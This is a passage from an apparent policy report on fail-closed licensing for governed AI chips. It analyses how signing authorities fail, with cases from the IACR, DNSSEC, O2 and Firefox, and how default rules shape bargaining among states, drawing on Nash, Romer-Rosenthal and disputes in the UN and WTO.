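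A power to extend old rules may turn into the normal way of governing. When the Export Administration Act, which governed American exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, expired in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency and kept the regulations in force by executive order. Presidents renewed the emergency every year until Congress passed a new law 17 years later, in 2018. Passing a new statute took Congress as well as the president, but the president alone could keep the old rules going, much as a few approvers can under flexHEG.

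Officials could keep the export rules in force under a new legal basis because the people reading the rules could accept the change, whereas a chip would accept only the keys it already had. A law with a sunset date would therefore have to order the regulator to sign a permanent release before the regulator's mandate ran out, or require chipmakers to build the sunset date into the chips.

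## How often signing systems fail, and how they recover

Spare licences, successor keys and recovery custodians all add cost and create new ways to cheat. If signing authorities almost never failed, a designer could leave out most of these safeguards, and the case for chips that stop would be much stronger. Nobody has run governed chips long enough to count missed licences, so the nearest evidence comes from other systems that depend on a signature, a certificate or an official permission.

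### One lost key share

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for cryptographers, elects its officers with Helios, a voting system that encrypts every ballot. In 2025 the society divided the decryption key among three trustees and required all three to take part in the count. According to its announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), this was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding to read votes or decide the outcome.

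One trustee then permanently lost his key. Nobody could decrypt the result, so the IACR annulled the election and immediately began a new one. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* quotes the IACR calling the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". According to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results*, the trustee resigned and the IACR moved to a 2-of-3 scheme.

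heise online's *WTF* remarks that these experts had evidently thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Their new rule accepts more of the first risk to reduce the second, since two trustees can now read the votes without the third.

The old ballots could not be decrypted because members had already encrypted them to a key that needed all three shares. A signing authority that loses a key this way can usually make a new one and carry on, provided that the devices checking its signatures will accept the new key. Petrie's chips with public keys in mask ROM would not accept one, so for them the loss would be as permanent as it was for the ballots.

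### How the odds depend on k and n

Suppose each custodian is unavailable with probability p, independently of the others. A k-of-n scheme fails when the number of missing custodians, j, reaches the blocking minority. The chance of failure is

P = Σ C(n, j) p<sup>j</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n − j</sup>, added up from j = n − k + 1 to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j custodians out of n. If p is 5%, each custodian is away for about 18 days a year, and the formula gives these results:

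| Scheme | Calculation | Chance of failure | Time per year without a signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-of-3 | 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup> | 14.3% | 52 days |
| 2-of-3 | 3 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>3</sup> | 0.7% | 2.6 days |
| 5-of-9 | five or more of nine missing | about 0.003% | 17 minutes |

Frequent renewal makes small risks add up. Suppose each custodian has a 0.1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, or about one missed week in 19 years. A 3-of-3 scheme with weekly renewal needs 156 signatures a year, so its chance of missing at least one renewal in a year is 1 − 0.999<sup>156</sup>, or about 14%. Over a chip's five-year life, the chance is about 54%. For a 2-of-3 scheme, the yearly chance is about 1 in 6,400.

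Under Buterin's weekly scheme, one missed renewal would stop the hardware. With longer licences, chips stop only if an outage outlasts the T − r days in reserve. The formula cannot predict that, because it depends on how long outages last as well as how many there are. A custodian who is away 5% of the time might take a day off every three weeks or fall ill for 18 days in a row, and only the illness would threaten a chip with a week in reserve.

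### The internet's root key

The best-documented signing authority protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A security extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that a computer can tell whether anyone has altered an answer. The chain of signatures leads up to one key for the root zone, which is the top of the system. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation, manages that key.

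Resolvers, the servers that look up domain names for users, don't have to check these signatures. Those that do are fail-closed. If the root's signatures expired, they would reject the answers, and their users couldn't reach websites or send email.

ICANN keeps the root key in hardware security modules at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, staff meet at one of the sites with "trusted community representatives" from around the world for a signing ceremony. At least three of the seven representatives assigned to the site must normally attend, so the ceremony can't normally go ahead if five are absent. At the ceremony, they use the root key to sign the keys that will do the everyday signing for the next quarter. An authority for AI chips could supply its signing machines with keys in the same way.

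On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, a safe would not open. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020), a presentation by the ICANN executive in charge, describes how a locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, a job made harder by the safe's anti-burglary features. The staff worried that the representatives would have to fly home before the safe was open. ICANN had a complete replica of the site in Virginia, which IANA offered as a fallback in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). The ceremony took place in El Segundo four days late.

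Users noticed nothing, because the ceremony was preparing signatures for April to June. ICANN had about seven weeks to spare and used four days. In its first ten years of holding these ceremonies, it had solved every earlier problem on the same day.

The next ceremony was harder to save. It was due in Virginia on 23 April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most international travel. Three of the site's seven representatives lived in the United States, but only two of them could come on that date. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranks four options:

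1. Hold the ceremony as planned.
2. Find a date when all three American representatives could attend, with nobody to spare if one fell ill.
3. Hold it in Los Angeles with local staff, without the usual number of representatives in the room.
4. Stop signing the root zone and persuade the people who run resolvers all over the world to turn off their checks.

Without a ceremony or the fourth option, the checks would have begun to fail in July. ICANN chose a form of the third option. Four of the seven representatives sent their credentials to stand-ins in Los Angeles and took part by video. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, locked the later ones away and released them each quarter, so they didn't need another ceremony until February 2021.

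This was a good recovery, but much of it would not work for AI chips. The representatives trusted ICANN's staff with their credentials, whereas rival governments would be unlikely to send theirs to one office. ICANN had also designed its sites so that staff could act without the representatives in a disaster, although Davies admits that nobody had properly defined when they could do so. If a treaty body gave its staff the same power, they could bypass every member's veto.

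The fourth option would not be available. Resolver operators can turn off the checks because they control their own machines, so DNSSEC can become fail-open in an emergency if enough of them cooperate. Petrie's chips are designed to prevent their operators from turning off the checks.

Replacing the root key has been slow even in calmer times. ICANN postponed the first replacement from 2017 to 2018 because its measurements of who was ready were hard to interpret. It planned the second for 2021. A timeline from NOG.fi, a Finnish site for network operators, shows that the pandemic held up preparations for two years. It also shows that ICANN made a key in 2023 but abandoned it because the security modules had reached the end of their life. The key ICANN made in 2024 took over on 11 October 2026.

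Shortly before the switch to the new key, Wessels and Arends called the process smooth and predictable in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. They work for Verisign and ICANN, which carried out the switch, but the result mostly matched their description. ICANN said the change went as planned and that it was looking into reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found a few reports of problems. One administrator described mail stuck on servers with older versions of the Ubuntu operating system, and the owner of an ASUS router wrote that its firmware contained only the old key.

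ICANN had published the new key 21 months before the switch, and some machines still did not have it. AI chips that spent two years in a warehouse could miss a successor key in the same way. If they were fail-closed, they would reject every licence signed with that key until somebody installed it.

### Dates that nobody was watching

O2, a British mobile network, lost its data services at 4:30 in the morning on 6 December 2018. The regulator Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019) traces the failure to software from the Swedish supplier Ericsson, which failed when a certificate built into it expired. The outage affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers and lasted almost 23 hours. Engineers took about 12 hours to find a fix, then restored the network in stages to avoid overloading it.

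Ofcom cleared O2 of any breach. The company had tested the software, but nobody had told it about the certificate, and its tests could not have found the fault. O2 had unintentionally bought a fail-closed network.

Firefox users had a similar problem in May 2019. Mozilla, which makes the browser, signs its add-ons, and Firefox rechecked those signatures about once a day. When a certificate that the signatures depended on expired on 4 May, most add-ons stopped working as each browser made its daily check. Mozilla later explained that the staff who ran the signing system knew the certificate was about to expire but believed that Firefox ignored the expiry date.

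Mozilla issued a new certificate and began sending it to users within about 12 hours, through a channel it normally used for experiments. People who had turned that channel off had to wait for a new version of the browser. The repair was quick partly because Firefox still ran and could receive it. A governed chip would likewise need a part that keeps working after the rest has stopped and can accept both a new certificate and a new licence.

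Both companies still had their keys, so they could sign as soon as they understood the problem, and both failures were over within days. Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates also expired in 2026, but PCs kept starting because their firmware does not enforce the date. Whether an expiry causes an outage therefore depends on how somebody wrote the software years earlier, perhaps without deliberately deciding what should happen.

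### Offices that closed

Export licences are a closer match for the human side of chip licensing, because officials must decide whether to grant them. Exporters can't legally ship goods without a required licence, so the system fails closed for new sales, but goods already abroad keep working.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues these licences. Reuters reported in August 2025 that turmoil at the bureau had stalled thousands of applications, and quoted an official who called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. This happened even though no key was missing and no law prevented officials from signing. Then Congress failed to pass a budget, and the bureau suspended most of its licensing work from 1 October to 12 November, except for urgent cases.

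Whether machines would keep renewing licences during a government shutdown depends on who maintains the machines. During the previous long shutdown, in the winter of 2018–19, the internet company Netcraft counted more than 80 US government website certificates that had expired because nobody had renewed them. Some of the sites became unreachable.

Companies can also close for good. Insteon, an American maker of smart-home devices, ran out of money after a planned sale fell through, and in March 2022 its owners handed it to a financial firm to sell off the assets, an alternative to formal bankruptcy. Its servers shut down in April without warning. Light switches still worked by hand, and devices could still communicate with each other inside the house, but customers could no longer control them through the app. In June, a group of customers bought what was left of Insteon and turned the servers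 back on.

Insteon's customers could restore service through a purchase because the servers and software still existed and somebody was legally entitled to sell them. A treaty body has no liquidator to arrange such a sale, and few governments would want its signing keys sold to the highest bidder.

| Case | Who had to act | Default | Length of the interruption | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
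| IACR election, 2025 | 3 of 3 trustees | Result stays sealed | Permanent for the first ballot | A new election |
| Root-key safe, 2020 | 3 of 7 representatives, with staff | Stop once existing signatures run out | None for users, 4 days for the ceremony | A locksmith |
| Root key in the pandemic, 2020 | The same | The same | None | Stand-ins, and nine months of signatures |
| O2, 2018 | Ericsson and O2 | Stop, unintended | Almost 23 hours | A software fix |
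| Firefox add-ons, 2019 | Mozilla | Add-ons stop | About 12 hours to the first fix, longer for some | A new certificate |
| US export licensing, 2025 shutdown | Government officials | No new licensed exports | 43 days | A budget |
| Insteon, 2022 | The company | Local functions run on, remote ones stop | About eight weeks | Customers bought the company |

A chip with 60 days in reserve would have outlasted every interruption here except the lost key share, which no reserve can outlast, and quite possibly the export backlog, which had no clear beginning or end. Two months therefore looks like a reasonable minimum for T − r if the aim is to survive ordinary accidents, though the figure comes from only a handful of cases. The regulator would have to wait the same two months for any refusal to take effect.

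### Failures that arrive together

The formula treated custodians as independent, which can be misleading because one event can keep several of them away. In April 2020, the tenth year of root-key ceremonies, a virus kept custodians at home. If the four representatives who lived abroad could not travel, five of the seven were unavailable on the planned date, just enough to block the ceremony. If absences were independent and each person had a 5% chance of being absent, the probability of this would be about 6 in a million for any one ceremony, or 1 in 4,000 over all 41 ceremonies up to then.

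A simple correction is to add a shared cause that disables everybody at once. If its probability is c, the total chance of failure becomes c + (1 − c)P. With the same 5% as before and c at 1%:

| Scheme | Independent failures only | With a 1% shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 1.0% |

With the shared cause included, the 5-of-9 scheme is about 300 times as likely to fail as it first seemed. Adding more custodians would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from that cause.

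War can make many custodians unavailable at once by closing borders, cutting cables and putting custodians on opposite sides within a day. Laws can act just as suddenly. Nine custodians in nine American agencies could all be unable to sign if Congress misses a budget deadline. A sanctions law could forbid every custodian in one country to sign for chips in another, and a political veto can disable a whole body at once.

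Common suppliers are easier to overlook. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) reports that the fault that hit O2 also affected SoftBank users in Japan. Both companies used Ericsson's software, though a planner might have counted them as independent because they were on opposite sides of the world. ICANN's abandoned key of 2023 is a milder example, since a manufacturer can end support for every custodian's security module with one announcement.

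Designers can allow for this by counting how many custodians each country, supplier or legal system could remove, and keeping each count below the blocking minority. In a 5-of-9 scheme, no single cause should be able to remove more than four custodians. In a 6-of-9 scheme, the limit is three.

Scattering roles around the world is meant to prevent collusion, but Davies calls it "your worst enemy" in recovering from something like a pandemic. ICANN got through 2020 by gathering the credentials in one city. Custodians spread over nine countries would be less likely to fail together, but if five of them did, getting enough of them back would probably take longer.

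### What a clean record is worth

These cases don't give a failure rate, because successes are rarely reported and so can't be counted. O2's outage led to a regulator's inquiry, and cryptographers losing a key is newsworthy, but companies don't announce that they renewed their certificates on time. IANA (2026) did report a success, the root key's sixteenth consecutive audit with no exceptions.

The sixteen yearly audits cover 2020, the year of the drilled safe and the borrowed credentials. Auditors check whether an organisation followed its controls, and ICANN did, after revising some of them. An organisation can therefore pass its audit in a year when it narrowly avoided failure. Failures can also go unreported, because a private company that loses a signing key and quietly replaces it has little reason to tell anybody. These biases push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is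 larger.

The root zone has had valid signatures for about 65 quarters, since ICANN and its partners first signed it in July 2010. If the chance of missing a quarter were 4.5%, a run of 65 successes would still happen about one time in 20. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of about 17% a year. The true rate is probably far lower, given how much ICANN had in reserve each time, but that is a judgement about its organisation that the count alone cannot support.

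It would take about 300 years of operation without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an authority fails less than once in a hundred years. Thirty similar authorities could together provide that evidence in ten years, but each would have to publish how many signings were due, how many were late and by how long, the cause of each delay, and how many custodians were missing at the time. The number of missing custodians is the most useful of these figures, because it would show how often custodians fail together. Authorities should also report near misses such as the jammed safe, which are more common than failures.

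Chipmakers could collect better evidence before any chip had to stop by shipping chips that request licences on the normal schedule but only log when they would have halted. A few years of logs would reveal forgotten expiry dates, slow offices and broken channels, at almost no risk to owners. But they would reveal little about deliberate obstruction, because no custodian gains anything by withholding a licence that the chip does not need.

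## Who gains when the signers cannot agree

If the chips need the licence, a custodian can ask for something in return for signing. How much it can get depends largely on what would happen to everyone's chips if it refused. This default can therefore affect negotiations even in years when the custodians always sign on time.

### What each side keeps if talks fail

The mathematician John Nash gave the standard account of this in *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). He considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but have to agree on how to share the gain. He measured each person's gain relative to what they would get without cooperating, which economists now call the disagreement point.

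Nash assumed that both people are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He then listed conditions that a bargain between them should meet, for example that no other available bargain would be better for both. Only the bargain that makes the product of their two gains as large as possible meets all the conditions. If the two can pay each other in money, they both gain the same amount under this bargain.

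Suppose states A and B must both sign before governed chips may run, and a working agreement is worth 100 to them together. (All figures in these examples are illustrative.) A owns many older chips that need no licence, while B depends entirely on governed ones.

- If the chips stop when talks fail, A is left with 30 and B with 0. An agreement adds 70, each side gains 35, and the final shares are 65 and 35.
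- If the chips run on under the old rules, each side is left with 40. An agreement adds only 20, each side gains 10, and the final shares are 50 and 50.

More generally, if A would be left with a and B with b, A's share is

a + (100 − a − b)/2 = 50 + (a − b)/2.

Only the difference between a and b affects how the two states divide the 100. If a stop left both states with nothing, they would still divide the 100 equally. The objection to fail-closed chips is therefore strongest when some signers depend on governed chips much more than others do.

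The formula also gives each state a reason to prepare for failure. If A spends 3 on a stock of ungoverned chips that adds 10 to its fall-back, its share rises by 5. If B does the same, the shares return to where they were and each state has wasted 3. Spending on ways to cripple the other side's chips raises a state's share in the same way.

Nash's theory can't be used to predict how often talks will fail, because two rational, fully informed people would always reach an agreement. Real governments bluff, so if A claims that it could live with a stop for a year, B may not believe it. In this example, when talks fail, the two states together lose 70 if the chips stop and 20 if they run on. The threat of a stop may frighten both sides into agreeing, as supporters of fail-closed chips can argue. But if talks failed 10% of the time with chips that run on, the threat would have to bring that below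 about 3% for the two states to be better off with chips that stop.

### Who writes the proposal

In Nash's model neither side controls what they discuss, but in many institutions one body drafts a proposal and the others can only accept or reject it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses this for public budgets. An official who wants to spend as much as possible puts a budget to the voters. If they reject it, the law prescribes a fall-back, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. Romer and Rosenthal showed that the worse this fall-back is for the voters, the more spending the official can get them to approve. In a paper the following year, they called the fall-back the reversion point.

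The same could happen with a cap on training runs. Suppose an agency drafts each new ruleset and wants the cap as high as possible. It needs the signature of a state whose ideal cap is 60 and which dislikes a cap above 60 as much as one the same distance below it.

| If the state rejects the draft | Highest cap it will accept |
| --- | --- |
| The chips stop, which amounts to a cap of 0 | 120 |
| The old cap of 50 stays | 70 |
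| The old cap of 60 stays | 60 |

Stopping the chips by default gives the loosest rules here, although it looks like the strictest option, because the agency can threaten the state with having no working chips. Romer and Rosenthal made a similar point about government programmes with a sunset date. If legislators can't bear to let a programme end, the threat of its ending may strengthen the agency that proposes its budget.

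Some evidence for this comes from Oregon. Before 1987, if voters there rejected a school district's proposed budget, the fall-back was often a budget of zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fall-back. This is good evidence that changing a default can shift power. The effect would probably be smaller among major states, because they can draft their own rulesets and argue for them, whereas Oregon's voters couldn't put a rival budget on the ballot.

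### A signer that has escaped its own controls

A signer that can keep its own chips running through a stop has the most to gain from one. Aarne and Petrie describe such a hold-up under rules that expire unless all the approvers sign new ones:

1. One state finds a way to bypass the controls on its own chips, and keeps this secret.
2. When the current ruleset is about to expire, it refuses to sign another.
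3. The other states' chips lock down, while its own carry on.
4. It can then use its lead, or demand concessions in return for its signature.

In the earlier example, suppose the bypass raises what A keeps during a stop from 30 to 80. The agreed shares become 90 for A and 10 for B. If the chips ran on instead, A might keep 50, because it would no longer have to obey the cap, and B might keep 40. The agreed shares would then be 55 for A and 45 for B.

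Aarne and Petrie also have a simple model of whether a state would cheat on an agreement, though they don't apply it to the default. Keeping the agreement is worth 1. Cheating sets off an unrestricted race, and is worth

W × (1 − p) × q,

where W is the value of winning the race, p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and q is the chance that whoever cheats first will win. Losing counts as zero. With W at 1.5 and p at 10%, cheating pays only if q is above 74%.

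A side that bypasses the controls already has an advantage while its rivals obey the old rules, and it would gain more if their chips stopped. Suppose q is 65% if the rivals' chips keep running and 85% if they stop. Cheating is then worth about 0.88 if the chips keep running and 1.15 if they stop, so the default alone could decide whether cheating is worthwhile. The model also assumes that the rivals will abandon the restrictions too once they detect the cheating. They can't do that on governed chips that have stopped, so a stop is worse for them than it is in the model.

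The cheating state would have some trouble hiding what it had done. Its chips should have stopped with the rest, so inspectors who measured a data centre's power draw might notice that it was still working. The state could falsely claim to be running older, ungoverned chips, and inspectors would need a reliable count of those chips to disprove it. Its rivals would also need time to investigate before their own rules expired, which is a reason to renew them well before then.

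### Positions under softer defaults

A baseline ruleset reduces the harm a refusal can do, because B would lose its frontier projects but keep most everyday uses. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline broad enough for most uses other than research could make a separate extension rule unnecessary. Such a baseline might also make states more willing to give up a veto over new rules, because a state that disliked a new ruleset could let its chips revert to the baseline.

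How extensions change the bargaining depends on how many signatures they require. If any one approver can extend the old rules, B can do so itself, and A's refusal threatens nobody. If two of the three approvers must sign, B needs a third state, C, which may ask for something in return. If B expects an even chance that C will sign, A and B can each expect the average of their payoffs from a stop and from running on.

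| If A and B do not agree | A keeps | B keeps | Agreed shares | Joint loss if talks fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips stop | 30 | 0 | 65 and 35 | 70 |
| C may sign an extension (even chance) | 35 | 20 | 57.5 and 42.5 | 45 |
| Chips revert to the baseline | 35 | 25 | 55 and 45 | 40 |
| Old rules run on | 40 | 40 | 50 and 50 | 20 |

The table leaves out whatever C charges for its help. B might have to give C part of its share before B even starts bargaining with A.

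The softer defaults give a fairer split but reduce the pressure to agree. A state that is content with the old rules has little reason to negotiate new ones while the old rules stay in force, even if new evidence shows the old rules are too loose.

### Unanimity and supermajorities

Aarne and Petrie's basic proposal requires unanimity for new rulesets so that any state can block rules that a group writes for its own political ends. But a restriction then needs the agreement of the state least worried about the risk, and a larger group is likely to include a less worried state. More approvers also take longer to agree, while AI keeps changing. Smaller states could share a single approver's position, which would give them some reason to join.

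The alternative is to require only k of n votes. States could have different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate for one. The other voters could then outvote the least worried state. But a majority could also use the rules against others, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mainly by one country, or by pressing a leading developer to share its technology. The designers know of no mechanism that would guarantee neutral rules.

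A major state would therefore probably insist on having enough votes to form a blocking minority by itself, which takes n − k + 1. (Aarne and Petrie's figure, n − k, is one vote short.) Suppose there are 18 votes and a new ruleset needs 15. Three major states have four votes each, and six smaller states have one each. If any major state refuses, at most 14 votes remain, so each major state has a veto. A ruleset passes only if all three major states and at least three smaller ones support it, which makes it harder to pass than if the three major states decided alone.

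States might accept being outvoted if they couldn't tell who would be in the minority. Aarne and Petrie note that some people would welcome a supermajority that could restrain a single state, because it would guard against concentrated power. But the leading AI states can probably already guess whose chips the others would most like to restrict.

Who gains from a deadlock depends on both the voting rule and the default. If the rules stay frozen, a veto preserves the old ruleset, so the state least worried about risk can block any tightening. If the rules expire and the chips stop, each state can still block changes, but it can also stop everyone's chips by refusing to renew the rules. The less worried state can still refuse a tighter cap, but a more worried state can refuse to renew the loose one. The state that could better endure a stop would have the stronger position.

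### A veto as a form of consent

Some people may want every major state to have the power to stop the chips. Aarne and Petrie describe the argument, without endorsing it, that frontier AI could affect everybody and possibly threaten humanity's existence, so perhaps nobody should develop it unless all the major parties agree. The chips would then be working as intended if one party's objection stopped them. Petrie and colleagues mention a narrower version, in which large new training runs would need several states' approval if other ways of easing their rivalry had failed.

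This argument answers part of the objection about bargaining power. A state that is behind in AI usually has little say over what the leader builds, even though it would share the consequences if something went wrong. If chips run on when the signers cannot agree, the leader can keep working despite the others' objections. A stop gives the others leverage, which they might use to demand safety tests or a share of the benefits.

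"Consent" is a less convincing description when a state refuses to sign for unrelated reasons. It might, for example, sign only in return for lower tariffs or an end to sanctions. The citizens of states without a key would not have consented to anything either. Requiring states to publish their reasons for refusing might embarrass the worst offenders but couldn't make them sign.

The argument also supports stopping only the work that endangers everybody. Letting one government close another country's hospitals over a disagreement about frontier training would be hard to justify. Aarne and Petrie find a veto most feasible if it stops only research chips.

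A leading state might refuse to join on these terms. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state with a good enough chance of winning outside an agreement stays out unless the others offer it concessions. A harsh default would increase the concessions needed. The negotiators would therefore have to bargain over the default before it could affect later negotiations.

### Iran, where sanctions returned without a vote to restore them

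The UN Security Council has deliberately used a default of this kind. To act, it normally needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. If Iran broke the deal, Russia or China might veto a resolution to restore the sanctions.

The Council therefore reversed the default in advance. Under the "snapback" in resolution 2231, a party to the deal could complain of significant non-performance, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that continuation, and no other member could veto the return of sanctions. Russia and China accepted this arrangement when the Council adopted the resolution unanimously, as the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint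 Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) shows.

If nobody complained, the whole framework would expire after ten years, in October 2025. Inaction therefore favoured Iran until someone complained, and Iran's opponents after that. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained in August 2025.

Britain tried to bargain with the default, under which sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to continue relief. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, the British representative said her country had offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with nuclear inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations, but that Iran had not done so. On 19 September a draft to continue the relief got four votes, with nine against and two abstentions,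 too few to pass even without a veto. A second attempt a week later failed by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force from 27 September.

The default gave the three European states leverage, but it did not get them a deal or settle whether the sanctions applied. In June 2026, Russia and China still maintained that nobody had validly triggered the snapback, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The dispute had kept the committee that oversees the sanctions from working normally.

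A chip whose licence had expired would stop even if two permanent members disputed the expiry, so nobody could carry on as if the default had not taken effect. Unlike the snapback, a licence also expires without a complaint. The snapback mainly hurt Iran, which had no vote, whereas a state that stopped every governed chip would normally stop its own too. It would therefore have more reason to hesitate, unless it had found a bypass or owned plenty of ungoverned chips.

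### North Korea, where the rules outlived the inspectors

The UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea have no expiry date, but the panel of eight experts that investigated violations needed a new mandate every year. For 14 years the Council renewed the mandate unanimously. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed another one-year renewal, which 13 members supported and on which China abstained. The panel ended, while the sanctions remained in force (Associated Press, 2024).

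The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records that Russia wanted the panel's renewal tied to a one-year sunset clause on the sanctions. The sanctions would then have expired by default, and Russia could have vetoed their renewal each year. South Korea's representative called the conditions completely unacceptable, and the Council did not adopt them.

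Russia had little to lose if the talks failed. The American representative said the panel had begun to report Russia's own violations, which Russia dismissed as unfounded insinuations. If the Americans were right, ending the panel benefited Russia. The other members could reject Russia's demand for a sunset clause, but they couldn't keep the panel without Russia's agreement.

A governed chip would enforce its frozen rules without a panel of experts, so the rules would not lose their force as quickly. But inspectors would still be needed to count chips, check factories and look for tampering. If their mandate expired every year, a state with a secret data centre could veto its renewal. The chips would keep enforcing their rules, but nobody would be checking whether a state had found a way around them. An agreement with frozen rules should therefore not let one state end the inspectors' mandate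 by refusing to renew it.

### The WTO, where losing countries appeal to an empty court

The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles trade disputes in two stages. A panel rules first, and the losing country may appeal to the Appellate Body. WTO members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, but they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case. Every WTO member must agree to the appointment of a new judge.

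The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO Appellate Body because it says the judges overstepped their mandate. The body has had too few judges to hear an appeal since December 2019, and all seven seats are now vacant. McLoone (2026), in *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, reports that the hundredth refusal came on 25 September 2026.

A country that loses a WTO dispute can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case, so the ruling never takes effect. The director of the WTO's legal affairs division counted 25 such appeals, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States filed one on 24 February 2026, against a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits in a case that China had brought. On the same day, it blocked the appointment of new judges for the 95th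 time, according to Kanth (2026) in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

The deadlock has lasted seven years partly because governments can tolerate it, since trade continues and countries still bring cases. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told reporters that the system's failure was a myth but conceded that an appeal "goes into the void", according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). If all trade had stopped in December 2019, governments would surely have found a solution sooner, and the United States might have won large concessions in return for its agreement. Frozen rules on chips could produce a similar stalemate, in which the states that like the old cap have no reason to end it.

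Other members have built a partial substitute. By March 2026, 61 had joined an arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals between them, and it had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The members could set it up after the Appellate Body had failed, because governments can agree to obey new judges. Governed chips would reject a new authority's signatures unless they already had its key or the old custodians could still add it.

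A restriction also lapsed at the WTO, whose members had agreed since 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads. The agreement needed consensus to continue, and it expired on 30 March 2026 when members failed to reach one. Developing countries worried about lost revenue could end it by withholding their agreement, without persuading the others to allow duties. By May, 60 of the 166 members had accepted a permanent ban among themselves. If restrictions on chips lapsed in the same way, a state that wanted larger training runs could get them by refusing to renew the cap, and its rivals could only limit their own.

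### What would settle the argument

The history of these institutions doesn't show how often a harsh default leads to a deal, because negotiators seldom say publicly that they gave in for fear of the alternative. The North Korea panel may have been renewed unanimously 14 times because nobody wanted to end it, or because some members quietly got what they asked for. Private records of those negotiations would be more useful than more voting records for answering this question.

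An inventory of chips could settle whether a stop would favour any of the likely signers. If they all depended on governed chips to about the same degree, a stop would favour none of them, and the objection about bargaining power would be much weaker. If one of them had enough ungoverned chips to keep its frontier projects going for a year, fail-closed rules would give it a lasting advantage. The gap should narrow as the older, ungoverned chips wear out, so a default that would be unfair in the first years might become acceptable later.

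Tests by hostile engineers could show how hard it is to bypass the controls, and trial inspections could show whether inspectors would notice a bypass within the 30 or 60 days left on the other states' licences. If they usually did, the hold-up would be much less attractive.

Governments could also run negotiation exercises before signing anything. Several teams of experienced officials would get the same dispute over a training cap, but some would be told that the chips stop if the signers cannot agree, and others that the chips run on. The organisers could compare how often the talks failed and what each side gave up. The officials might take more chances than they would in office because no real chips would be at risk, but the exercises would at least test the claim that a stop makes agreement more likely.

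No such test can show whether one major state should be able to halt frontier AI for everyone. Supporters of that power have to accept that a state may sometimes use it to win a trade concession, while opponents have to accept that the leading states may train a dangerous system over the objections of others who would also suffer if it went wrong.

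## What a stop would cost and what a lapse would cost

A default that gives one state an unfair advantage in negotiations may still be the right choice if the alternative would do far more damage. The two harms to compare are a wrongful stop, in which chips halt although nobody entitled to halt them has decided to, and a lapse, in which chips run outside limits that should apply to them.

### When stopping is the better default

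Let p<sub>s</sub> be the yearly chance of a wrongful stop and C its cost. Let p<sub>l</sub> be the yearly chance of a lapse and H its harm. Stopping is the better default when

p<sub>s</sub> × C < p<sub>l</sub> × H.

The two sides need different probabilities, so comparing only C with H is not enough. Accidents happen to signing systems whatever the chips do afterwards, but people also respond to the default. If chips stop, an enemy has a reason to destroy the keys. If limits lapse, owners have a reason to block messages, and a regulator's refusal has no effect. Each probability must therefore assume that everybody knows which default applies.

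Suppose accidents outlast the chips' reserve of licences in 1% of years, and take two schemes with invented costs:

- A domestic scheme covers every AI chip in a large country. A stop costs $50 billion and a lapse $5 billion. Sabotage adds one percentage point to the chance of a stop. Evasion adds four points to the chance of a lapse, since the owners are mostly well-known companies that inspectors can visit.
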